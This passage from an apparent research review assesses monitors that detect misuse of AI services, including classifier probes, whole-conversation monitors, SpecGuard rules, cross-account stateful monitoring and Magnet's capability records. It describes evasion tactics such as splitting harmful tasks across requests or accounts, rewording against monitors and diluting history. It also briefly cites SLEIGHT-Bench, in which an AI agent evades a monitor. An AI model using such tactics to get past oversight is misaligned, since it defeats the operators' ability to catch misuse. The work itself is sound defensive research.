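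These counts also depend on who is attacking. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system in the third row, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came from something other than reading the prompt and answer together. The final system also refused slightly more often than the two before it. Its main advantage is that it needs about a fortieth of the computing of the single-exchange classifier.

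### How escalation saves computing

The first stage saves computation because it is a linear probe. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a suspicion score. The model computes the numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

Training the probe was harder, because it has to score an answer before the answer is finished. The training labels cover whole exchanges, but a harmful answer may begin with the same words as a harmless one. Penalising the probe for scoring those words as harmless would train it to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't get an answer flagged.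 For a similar reason, Forrest's group waited until several odd patterns had accumulated in a trace.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second stage runs an exchange classifier and combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the second stage cleared about 99% of those.

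The probe's score still counts in the decision because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with an exchange classifier's scores than two exchange classifiers' scores did with each other. This supports the design, but the comparison used only attacks, so it doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier also differ in which harmless questions they flag.

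The system may refuse some users, such as chemists, far more often than the average of once in 2,000 questions. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, and Sharma and colleagues had found that their classifiers added more refusals on chemistry questions than on other subjects.

Every question in these attack tests was forbidden on its own, so the results give little evidence of how the classifiers would handle a harmful project made up of requests that each look acceptable.

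### Rereading the conversation as it grows

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a monitor to catch harmful projects that are split into harmless-looking requests. They also split harmful tasks for AI agents this way to build a collection called DecomposedHarm, and had people check the splits. In the agent part of the collection, each harmful task has three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven.

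Chen and colleagues' sequential monitor rereads all of the user's requests whenever a new one arrives. It estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal and halts the conversation if the estimate crosses a threshold. According to Pramod and colleagues' summary of the results, Chen and colleagues tried ten language models as the monitor. Small models whose instructions included worked examples or told them to reason step by step did better than more expensive reasoning models. Mixing random harmless requests into the sequence made the harmful goal harder to recognise.

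Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested the idea again. They used a language model to fill in the agent's replies and tool calls, so that each list of requests became a full conversation. They tried nine versions of the original monitor's instructions. With five of these, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, caught between 93% and 95% of the harmful conversations while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

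The other four versions, which all included worked examples, couldn't meet that limit. They gave the highest possible suspicion score to between 10% and 31% of the harmless conversations, so no threshold could separate those from the harmful ones. With another model, Qwen3.6, only two of the four failed this way, so instructions that work well for one model may need retesting on another.

Pramod and colleagues compared a monitor that read only the agent's latest message with one that read the whole conversation so far. The second had a higher AUROC, by 0.03 to 0.09, with all nine models they tested both ways. With Gemma 4, recall rose from 78% to 96%.

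If each part of these tasks had looked harmless by itself, a monitor without memory should have caught few of them. Given the 78%, many of the conversations must have included a step that looked suspicious by itself, such as drafting an email that asks employees for their passwords. These figures probably overstate how well either monitor would do against tasks that were split up more carefully.

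In the Oxford test, Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into about half the gaps between harmful ones, and recall fell by only one to five percentage points. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation still processes the earlier harmful requests, whereas stide (the detector that lists normal call sequences) lost anything that fell outside its window. But the filler came from unrelated tasks and nobody had chosen it to mislead the monitor, so the test measured resistance to distraction, which is easier than resistance to mimicry.

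Rereading the whole conversation after every message takes a lot of computation. If a conversation has N messages of equal length, the monitor processes 1 + 2 + ... + N = N(N + 1)/2 messages in all. For 72 messages, that is 2,628, or 36.5 times as many as reading each message once. An operator can reduce the computation by storing earlier results, as Anthropic does for its exchange classifier, or by running the monitor less often.

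Small models also keep the cost down. The monitor that reads the whole conversation still had an AUROC of 0.94 with a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Asking the monitor to reason step by step was not worth the money here. With Gemma 4, the monitor wrote 49 to 80 times as much text, and AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.04. With Qwen3.6, it wrote 38 to 113 times as much, and AUROC fell slightly.

On prompt injection, the whole-conversation monitor did hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.52 on Gemma 4. Every conversation in this part of the benchmark contained a planted instruction, even the harmless ones, where the agent ignored it, so a monitor looking for malicious content found it in both kinds. When Pramod and colleagues told the monitor to rate the agent's latest action and use the rest of the conversation only as context, AUROC rose to 0.985. On decomposition, the same change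 lowered AUROC by less than 0.01.

### Alarms at the wrong moment

Pramod and colleagues got these results by running 17 monitor configurations on a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts. The configurations differed in whether they read only the latest message or the whole conversation, and in whether they judged the content or the agent's action. Three used ready-made safety classifiers.

The benchmark also measures when a monitor raises its first alarm. For every harmful transcript, Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that opens at the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful. The window closes at the first tool call at or after the message in which the agent commits to the overall goal, which they treat as the moment it carries out that goal. In the fraudulent-email example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. The median window is much shorter,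 at ten messages for decomposition and two for prompt injection.

A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first alarm falls inside the window. Pramod and colleagues look for the threshold that gives the most such alarms while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

They fix the false-positive rate instead of reporting F1 because F1 changes with the base rate, as its formula shows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

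A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has 90% precision and an F1 of 0.90 if half the transcripts are harmful. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the same monitor has a precision of about 0.9% and an F1 of about 0.02. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the same in both cases, and an operator can set that rate using harmless traffic alone.

Pramod and colleagues chose the 10% limit because most of the monitors could meet it. At a 2% limit, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold.

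These are the results for four of the monitors, all running on Gemma 4:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: recall | Decomposition: first alarm in window | Injection: recall | Injection: first alarm in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message only | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation, judging its content | 96% | 17% | Misses the 10% limit | Misses the 10% limit |
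| Whole conversation, judging the agent's action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious quotations picked out by a first model call | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor with the highest recall on decomposition had the worst timing of the four. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early. The timing figures are optimistic because Pramod and colleagues picked the best threshold for each monitor after seeing the results. When they set the thresholds in advance using separate harmless transcripts, the share of first alarms inside the window fell from 17% to 4% for the content monitor and from 50% to 38% for the monitor that uses quotations.

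Some of this apparent failure comes from how the benchmark defines harm. The content monitor often raised its alarm at the user's request, one message before the agent acted on it. That alarm would have prevented the harm, but the benchmark doesn't count it as well-timed because the window starts with the agent's message. When Pramod and colleagues ignored the monitor's scores on everything except the agent's messages, its share of well-timed alarms rose from 17% to 41%.

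Of 21 examined alarms that came more than one message early, 18 were for preparation, such as drafting the fraudulent email or looking for a target's login details. Two were for steps that were already harmful, which means the benchmark's label was late, and one had no basis.

Every user in the harmful decomposition transcripts is an attacker, so stopping them during preparation harms no innocent user. But innocent people also draft security notices and look up colleagues' addresses. If the benchmark's harmless conversations contain too little of this work, its false-positive rate will understate how often a monitor that reacts to such work would flag innocent people. The timing result is better evidence of what the monitors react to than of how much harm they would let through.

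Tests with refusals support the same conclusion. Pramod and colleagues edited copies of the harmful decomposition transcripts so that the agent refuses where it would first have done something harmful. On nine models, the content monitor still flagged between 82% and 99% of these copies, and usually gave the refusal itself a high suspicion score. Monitors that judged actions rarely flagged the refusal, but most of them had already flagged between 28% and 48% of the copies before it. Such an alarm prevents no harm, since the agent was about to stop anyway, but it could still help an operator find people attempting misuse.

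### Rules that need evidence from the reply

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that avoid raising an alarm over a request the model has refused. It reduces each turn (a user's message and the model's reply) to 15 true-or-false statements. Six describe the message, such as whether it states a harmful goal or asks the model to continue. Seven describe the reply, such as whether it gives procedural detail or effectively refuses. The other two carry information forward from earlier turns. None of the statements is a verdict such as "this is an attack", because the rules would then only repeat a judgement already made elsewhere.

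Ten rules state which combinations of facts are forbidden. Li and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, in which F means "at some turn" and X means "at the next turn". One of the rules is

F(harmful goal ∧ X(request to continue ∧ help))

where ∧ means "and". "Help" is short for a reply that has substantive content, includes at least one kind of usable detail, and is not an effective refusal. The rule forbids a conversation in which the user states a harmful goal and, at the next turn, asks the model to continue and gets help.

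SpecGuard compiles each rule into a finite automaton, a simple machine that is in one of a few states and can change state once per turn. The automaton for this rule has three states, which we can call searching, waiting and violation. It starts in searching. If the user states a harmful goal at turn 3, the automaton moves to waiting. If the user then asks to continue at turn 4 and the reply helps, it moves to violation and stays there. If not, it stays in waiting if the user states a harmful goal again at turn 4, and otherwise returns to searching.

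Four of the rules examine a single turn and six examine two neighbouring turns. To link turns that are further apart, the rules depend on the two facts that carry information forward. In live use, SpecGuard holds each reply until the automata have processed it, and releases it only if no rule matches. Each alarm includes the rule, the turns involved and the words that triggered it.

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations from existing collections:

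| Collection | Conversations | Recall | False-positive rate per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData, English | 2,834 | 90.7% | 3.6% |

SpecGuard was compared with four safety classifiers that other groups had released. Their highest recall on the three collections was 63%, 49% and 58%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because they read each turn alone and used their standard thresholds. ShieldGemma, for example, caught only 9.5% of the harmful conversations in the English part of SafeDialBench, but it flagged only 0.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.94 for SpecGuard, so a lower threshold would have closed much of the gap in recall.

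The rules about neighbouring turns contributed less than SpecGuard's overall design might suggest. Without them, it would still have caught about 97% of the harmful Chinese conversations, 88% of the English ones in SafeDialBench and 80% of those in SafeMTData. Most of these attacks could be detected from a single turn, sometimes combined with what SpecGuard had retained about the conversation's subject. The rules were still well worth adding, since they caught another 381 harmful conversations and caused only 20 more false alarms.

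SpecGuard has the strengths of older rule-based intrusion detection. A reviewer can see why it raised an alarm, and a developer can change one rule without retraining anything. It also needs no language model and takes about 14 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary computer processor.

SpecGuard improves on a scanner that searches for known attack patterns because its rules refer to facts about the conversation rather than particular strings of text. In principle, one rule can therefore cover many wordings. But SpecGuard establishes those facts with 52 text matchers, which rely on Chinese and English word lists and patterns. If an unfamiliar wording gets past the matchers, the rule lacks the fact it needs. Wagner and Soto's complaint that a slightly altered attack no longer matches the rule still applies to the matchers.

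Li and colleagues prove that each automaton raises an alarm exactly when its rule is satisfied. The proof takes the 15 facts as given and does not cover whether the matchers got them right. The same ten rules produced almost four times as many false positives on the English part of SafeDialBench as on the Chinese part, so the difference must come from the matchers or the conversations. None of the three collections is a sample of ordinary traffic. If misuse were rare, nearly all alarms would be false even at the lowest of these false-positive rates.

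### Limits of constructed conversations

The Oxford benchmark is mostly artificial. Its starting points come from published collections, but Gemma 4 wrote the rest of each transcript, including the tool results. No tools ever ran, so the searches return plausible results Gemma 4 generated, even where a real search might have failed or returned something irrelevant.

Gemma 4 was also given the user's real goal when it wrote the decomposition transcripts, so it could have left hints that a monitor might pick up. Pramod and colleagues checked this by regenerating 50 of the harmful conversations without revealing the goal. The monitor's AUROC fell only from 0.885 to 0.881, which makes this kind of leak unlikely but doesn't rule out others.

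The labels for the start of harm in these transcripts also come from a language model. A model from a different family independently labelled 40 transcripts and chose exactly the same message as the first in 67.5% of them. The median window is only ten messages, so these disagreements could change a monitor's timing score.

An attacker also can't respond to a monitor in a fixed transcript. Pramod and colleagues tried to allow for this by having a language model reword the text around the harmful actions, using feedback from the monitor. The reworded transcripts evaded detection in at most 5 of 40 cases. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of 40 attacks designed for evasion, where a monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 never caught 20 of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attacker in SLEIGHT-Bench is the AI agent itself, which chooses its own actions. A human misusing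 an AI service has more freedom than the rewording test allowed but less control than the agent in SLEIGHT-Bench, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often such a person would succeed.

The collections also contain only attacks that somebody has already described. All the harmful conversations in SafeMTData, for example, come from one automated method. High recall on them shows that a monitor recognises that family of attacks, but not how well it would detect a new one.

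Anthropic's tests are stronger on these points, because people could adapt their attacks and the refusal rates came from real traffic. The tests also covered the software around the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak in the 2025 programme exploited a fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm, which a test on stored transcripts would have missed. But the tests covered only a few questions about one group of weapons, and a monitor that blocks those answers well may do much worse on fraud or hacking, where harmless and harmful requests are more alike.

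All these tests also keep each attack inside one conversation. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor caught nearly every attack split into smaller requests within one conversation, but only about 20% of attacks spread across several accounts.

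## Tests of monitors that link conversations and accounts

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time has to give the same verdict on the same text, whatever the user has asked elsewhere. If a user splits a harmful task across conversations so that each contains only questions many harmless people also ask, the monitor finds nothing wrong in any of them. A more capable language model wouldn't help, because the evidence of misuse appears only when the conversations are read together.

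To detect the combination, an AI company has to keep some record of earlier conversations, decide which ones belong together, and decide how long each record should count against a user.

### Choosing what to keep

The simplest record is a list of each user's latest queries. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, with a window of fewer than 100 queries. The method worked when about half of an attacker's queries were harmful, but failed when harmless queries pushed the harmful ones out of the window. Stide had the same problem with sequences longer than its window.

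They then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries, however old, and asked a language model whether the collection pointed to misuse. The simulated users had made between 10 and 400 queries. When Llama 3 70B made the decision, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single queries to 0.86 for users. Keeping the queries helped a smaller safety classifier much less, raising its AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.79. Harmless filler still raised the false-positive rate of every classifier they tried.

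Keeping the complete log doesn't solve the problem either. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three monitors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judged each session separately, one read the complete log in a single pass, and one read at most 50 entries that a ranking step had picked as the most surprising. The test had 26 attacks and 14 "hard" harmless cases whose pattern across sessions resembled an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. A second version of the attacks was worded to get past the monitor that judged sessions separately.

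| What the monitor reads | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms on hard harmless cases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| Complete log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| Up to 50 selected entries | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The complete log never filled more than 15% of the model's context window, so the model had all the evidence, but it still missed half of the reworded attacks. Pramod and colleagues had found that reading everything raised recall, but they tested single conversations with much less unrelated material.

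The evidence for selecting entries is still weak. There were so few scenarios that the differences could be due to chance, and Azarafrooz advises readers to treat every figure as only a rough indication of direction. The rewording was also aimed at a different monitor, not the one that selects entries. Flash, the detector based on provenance graphs, also looked robust until somebody designed an attack against detectors of its type.

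### Grouping similar requests from different accounts

Keeping a separate record for each user does little against someone who uses several accounts. Anthropic uncovered an espionage campaign in 2025 by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues' online stateful monitor is designed to combine such evidence while requests are still arriving.

When a request comes in, an ordinary monitor reads it with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system also computes an embedding of the text and compares it with the average embedding of each group of conversations. It adds the request to the most similar group, or starts a new group if none is similar enough. Each group keeps its suspicious entries sorted by score, without duplicates.

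Most requests get no further checks. A language model reviews the evidence only if the request is suspicious by itself, though not enough to refuse outright, or if its group contains enough evidence from different accounts. The system measures this group evidence by adding up the k highest scores in the group. It also requires k entries above a minimum score, so that one very suspicious conversation can't trigger a review of the whole group.

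Suppose k is 3, the minimum score is 0.4 and the sum has to reach 1.5. Three conversations from different accounts with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1.6, which triggers a review that none would have triggered alone. The reviewing model reads the new request with the most suspicious earlier entries, then allows or refuses it. Its instructions give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one. This is similar to waiting for a second alarm before acting, except that the alarms can come from different people.

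Grouping also makes the system fast enough for live use, because the system compares each new request only with the groups, not with every earlier conversation. If a million conversations fell into 10,000 groups, it would make 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. Regrouping all the conversations would take even more work, in proportion to the square of their number. Brown and colleagues report almost no added delay for about 99% of requests. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of groups.

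### The traffic tests

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid attacks on 50 cybersecurity tasks in recorded traffic from coding and web agents. They used GPT-4.1 mini for the standard monitor and for both stages of the stateful one. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
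|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Recall is measured per campaign, but the false-positive rate is measured per conversation. This makes the monitors look better than using the same unit for both would, because a monitor gets many chances to catch each campaign. If a campaign has ten conversations and a monitor flags each with an independent probability of only 8%, it flags at least one conversation in 57% of such campaigns. If only that conversation is refused, the other nine may continue.

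The false-positive rate is also high given how few conversations are attacks. One stream had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At a rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse something in about 400 harmless conversations. Even if it had flagged all 272 harmful conversations, only about 40% of the conversations it flagged would have been harmful. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the same rate would produce at least 147 false alarms for every true one.

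The stateful monitor also caught campaigns earlier. At the stricter setting, its slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. But this measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so some of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns.

Brown and colleagues found that the stateful monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. One likely reason is that more traffic brings more harmless requests that resemble each other and look slightly suspicious, which forces the operator to raise the thresholds. A large AI service might have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and nobody has published a test of this monitor at such a ratio.

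The harmless traffic was also fairly easy to recognise, because it came mostly from ordinary software and web tasks, while the attacks were exploit exercises that security students and professionals use for practice. Brown and colleagues treated these exercises as forbidden for the test, but did not claim that a real service should forbid them. A class of 30 students working on one exercise would produce 30 similar and moderately suspicious conversations from different accounts, which is the pattern the monitor is designed to detect.

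### Two months of attacks by informed testers

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. Unlike real attackers, they could see the suspicion scores and which group each request was in, and they could clear the monitor's memory of their own activity.

In the exercise, the monitor sometimes put related activity in different groups, which spread the evidence out and delayed the review. It also kept doubtful examples in a group's memory for too long, which caused false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues matched each request with several related groups instead of one, and limited the review to the most suspicious entries after removing duplicates.

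This helps with the doubtful examples only if worse ones replace them. The published procedure has no step for removing old entries, so an old, ambiguous conversation could remain part of the evidence in a group with little new activity.

After the changes, the monitor was still easier to get past in some ways than in others. It caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which testers wrote text to mislead the reviewing model, and all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation.

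The monitor was built for attacks spread over accounts, but the testers found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks that they tried repeatedly. People who look for a jailbreak tend to reuse variants of the same text, even after switching accounts, and these variants end up in the same group. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. As a single conversation grew longer, the flagging rate rose at first and then levelled off. This pattern is better evidence that the memory itself helps than the results of the traffic tests, because some of the improvement in those tests could have come from having a language model look at a suspicious request a second time.

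Memory across accounts also makes mimicry harder to repeat, because each reuse of wording that once got past the monitor adds to the evidence. But the six testers worked on a limited set of tasks, so their attempts probably resembled one another more than those of unconnected attackers would.

### A running list of capabilities

Grouping by similarity works poorly when the parts of a project have little in common. Code that sends email and the design of a web page belong to different subjects, but a fraudster may need both. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for parts that fit together, even if they aren't alike.

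Experts first write a fixed list of capabilities, meaning things a user could have obtained from the model, and specify which ones each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads what the AI model produced and answers yes or no for each capability on the list. The answers form a vector of ones and zeros. For a user with n sessions, the monitor then combines the vectors v₁ to vₙ into one:

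V = v₁ OR v₂ OR ... OR vₙ

An entry in V is 1 if any session so far had a 1 in the same position. Magnet flags the user when V contains a large enough share of the capabilities that one kind of attack requires.

Suppose an attack requires four capabilities and the monitor raises an alarm at three. With one digit per capability, a user's first session gives 1000, the second 0000 and the third 0110. The union is 1110, so the monitor raises an alarm. Repeating a session adds nothing, and two capabilities recorded a year apart count as much as two recorded in one afternoon.

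Magnet evaluates what the model produced and ignores the user's stated reasons, because anyone can say a request is for a school project. It also gives a reviewer a specific explanation for each alarm, such as that the model produced three of the four listed components.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other, based on Azarafrooz's design, used a compressed history of the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks.

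| Monitor | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 84.0% |

These results are consistent with 168 harmful scenarios and 168 harmless ones. If so, Magnet caught 126 harmful scenarios and raised six false alarms, while the compressed history caught 121 and raised seven. The comparison therefore gives good reason to keep some memory across sessions, but little reason to prefer either kind. Six false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios is a rate of 3.6%. If one user in 1,000 were harmful, Magnet would raise about 48 false alarms for every true one.

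Isak and Dressman also measured recall when an attacker fills the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the compressed history's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Recall did not fall steadily as copies were added, and at 15 copies the compressed history had higher recall than Magnet, 71% to 62%.

Some of this must be noise. Adding copies can't remove anything from a union, so Magnet's recall could never fall if the language model processed every session the same way each time. The results at 20 and 25 copies are more convincing, because the compressed history could hold only 20 messages and its recall was more than 20 percentage points below Magnet's in both cases.

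The introduction to *Magnet* also lists dilution with harmless sessions as a weakness of the compressed history. The results don't support this, because all the monitors kept roughly the same F1 as Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions.

Magnet links sessions only if they share a user ID, and Isak and Dressman assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to it. In the example with four capabilities, a user who obtained two capabilities through each of two accounts would never reach the threshold of three on either account. Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts, and the tests covered just two kinds of harm.

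### When a record should expire

Magnet never removes a capability from the record, so harmless users accumulate them too. A web developer, for example, may build a login form one month and write code that sends email the next. Isak and Dressman don't report a test on harmless accounts with long histories. Their harmless material came from sampled ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. The dilution test measured whether harmless sessions can hide an attack, not whether together they can be mistaken for one.

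A simple calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose each of three required capabilities appears in 0.5% of a harmless user's sessions, independently of the others. After n sessions, the chance that all three are on the user's record is

(1 − 0.995ⁿ)³

This is about 0.01% after ten sessions, 6% after 100 and 77% after 500. The 0.5% rate is invented, and many users will never come near some capabilities. But whatever the rate is, the chance can only rise with more sessions, so a threshold that works for new accounts may be much too low for old ones.

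*Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on copying a model by collecting its answers, includes a test closer to the one Magnet needs. It describes a suspicion score that builds up during a session, and reports no false alarms in 500 simulated harmless sessions of 50 queries each. But the part of the score that grows with session length reached only a fifth of its maximum in these sessions, so a harmless session of several hundred queries could score considerably higher.

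Intrusion detection research has directly measured how monitors lose evidence of past events. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the logs of a large company and gave each person and device a risk score that rose with every suspicious event and decayed with a fixed half-life. After six hours, a score of 0.4 falls below 0.01 if the half-life is one hour, but only to 0.34 if it is 24 hours.

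Lengthening the half-life from one hour to 24 hours raised false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day. With false alarms limited to ten a day, the longer half-life cut recall from 56% to 33%, because harmless events built up faster than evidence of attacks. These half-lives don't transfer to a chat service, where a user may hold only a few conversations a week, but the result shows that a longer memory can lower recall when reviewers have limited time.

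If a monitor forgets quickly, an attacker can evade it by waiting. Canale suggests using a separate detector for slow attacks instead of a longer half-life for all attacks. In Magnet, this might mean letting common capabilities expire after some weeks and keeping rare and dangerous ones much longer, but nobody seems to have tested that.

An anomaly detector also needs a record of normal traffic, which an attacker can contaminate. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied groups of accounts that work together to copy a model. The monitor compared each week's most closely coordinated group of accounts with those of earlier weeks. Detection fell from 95% to 12% when a campaign had grown slowly during the weeks the monitor learned from. Discarding old records makes this worse, because the contaminated weeks become a larger share of the data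 that remains. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen copy of the older traffic for comparison.

### Joining the wrong people

The online stateful monitor can wrongly link strangers because it relies only on what they ask. Magnet makes this mistake less often, but it treats everything under one user ID as one person's work. A family may share a login, and a company may send thousands of customers' requests through a single account. Magnet would then add up the capabilities of everyone using the account, even if no individual had more than one.

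Khilar measured how often a monitor mistakes harmless groups for campaigns. In tests on real chat traffic, harmless teams evaluating a model from three or ten accounts set off the monitor in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as actual copying did. The monitor had learned to detect a coordinated shift in subject, which the teams' evaluations also produced.

When the resemblance is exact, no monitor that relies on queries can do better than a fixed limit. Let π be the share of weeks in which a harmless group behaves just like a campaign, and let α be the share of weeks in which the operator will accept a false alarm. If the monitor flags such behaviour with probability β, the harmless groups alone cause false alarms in a share πβ of weeks. This can't exceed α, so

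β ≤ α/π

With α at 1% and π at 20%, the monitor can catch at most 5% of campaigns. This is the same problem as the pharmacist and the poisoner, but with groups instead of single users.

The online stateful monitor is less prone to this than Khilar's, because it requires suspicious content as well as similarity. It wouldn't flag a hundred students with the same algebra homework, but it might still flag the security class.

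Wrongful linking is harder to avoid on larger services. Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable when colluding accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total, and on a real service their share would usually be far smaller. Starting from known offenders worked much better. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method recovered 96% to 100% of the full set, but this test used thresholds and a campaign size that a real operator wouldn't know in advance.

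Indirect links also need limits. Canale's simulation let suspicion spread between people, devices and services that appeared in the same events. With ten false alarms allowed a day, this raised recall from 62% to 81% on attacks that crossed several systems, but only from 63% to 66% on the rest. It also connected unrelated people through widely shared services. Stopping suspicion from passing through anything with more than 50 connections cut false alarms from 633 to 368 a day, but also lowered recall from 76% to 70%. An AI company that linked accounts by internet address would likewise connect unrelated people at a university or a large office.

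Too few links cause false alarms as well as missed attacks. When up to 30% of the identifiers were missing from the simulated logs, the detectors that learned each user's habits raised 512 false alarms a day instead of 318, because they were comparing each user's activity with an incomplete record of that user's past.

### The cost to privacy

The online stateful monitor has to keep the text of suspicious conversations because the reviewing model reads it later. The system may therefore refuse a user's harmless request partly because of what other users wrote. Khilar also warns that pooling everyone's queries can let an outsider learn something about those queries from how the monitor behaves.

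Magnet needs to store much less. For a list of 100 capabilities, a user's record could be 100 bits, and the company could delete the conversations once the language model had read them. But those bits describe what a named account might be able to do, and they never expire. If the company has deleted the conversations, a reviewer can't check whether an entry was a mistake, and a user can't cite them in an appeal. Keeping the conversations for appeals would remove most of the privacy advantage.

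No published work measures these burdens for either Magnet or the online stateful monitor, and closing Magnet's main gap would add to them. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details, device fingerprints or internet addresses to follow a person from one account to another. Brown and colleagues (2025) suggest stronger identity or payment checks to make repeatedly opening accounts more expensive. Every new user would have to pass those checks, including people with good reasons to ask a sensitive question anonymously.

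## What deployed monitors have shown

Somebody has to respond to a deployed monitor's alarms, and the response can go wrong even when the monitor is right. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed security analysts about this work. For AI services, most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves, and some comes from reporters and lawsuits.

### What analysts mean by a false alarm

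Large organisations usually send the alarms from all their security tools to a security operations centre, where analysts check them. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 people at seven of them. Most of the centres were in Britain, and five of the seven monitored other organisations' networks for a fee. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers needed senior managers to give them access to staff.

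The paper's title comes from a lead analyst who estimated that 99% of alerts were false positives and added that "we still have to look at them". In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often reported security events that hadn't happened, and two disagreed. Those who gave figures differed widely. One found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

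The interviewees used "false positive" for two things. In a false alarm, nothing relevant to security has happened. In what one analyst called a benign trigger, the tool has correctly found what it was designed to detect, but there is a legitimate explanation. For example, one set of rules flagged every computer with a vulnerable version of Java. The rules were right every time, but many companies had a lot of old Java, so the analysts got a flood of alarms. In another case, a customer sold a piece of furniture whose name matched a database command, so each sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database.

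Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. The analysts they quote on this point didn't work at the centre that the figure came from, so the share of benign triggers there is uncertain. But the distinction is useful because a more accurate detector would remove false alarms but not benign triggers. When a security engineer asks an AI model to find a flaw in an employer's software, the request is a benign trigger. The monitor has identified the request correctly, and the operator has to know something about the engineer to clear the alarm.

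The study also gives some evidence on Axelsson's guess that a security officer would tolerate at most one false alarm for each true one. Analysts in these centres keep working when the ratio is far worse, but they trust some alarms less than others and have changed how they work as a result.

### How analysts cope

Survey respondents who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in large enterprises with fewer than 20 analysts. That is over 5,000 alerts per analyst, or about one every six seconds of an eight-hour shift, so nobody can read them all. Software combines alerts from several tools into a smaller number of alarms. Analysts write many of the rules for combining alerts themselves to suit their network, and the interviewees trusted these alarms more than those from any single tool. They had the least respect for commercial tools that raised an alarm without explaining why.

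Much of the checking depends on knowledge that isn't in the alarm. One team was misled when a customer's network went quiet on Fridays because of local working hours. Another investigated heavy traffic between two companies before learning that one had recently bought the other. A third investigated a burst of unusual network messages that came from a new security tool someone had installed without telling them.

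Analysts at centres that work for paying customers have a further reason to raise alarms. They worry about looking incompetent or incurring fines if they miss something, so they pass doubtful alarms on to the customer, who then has to check them.

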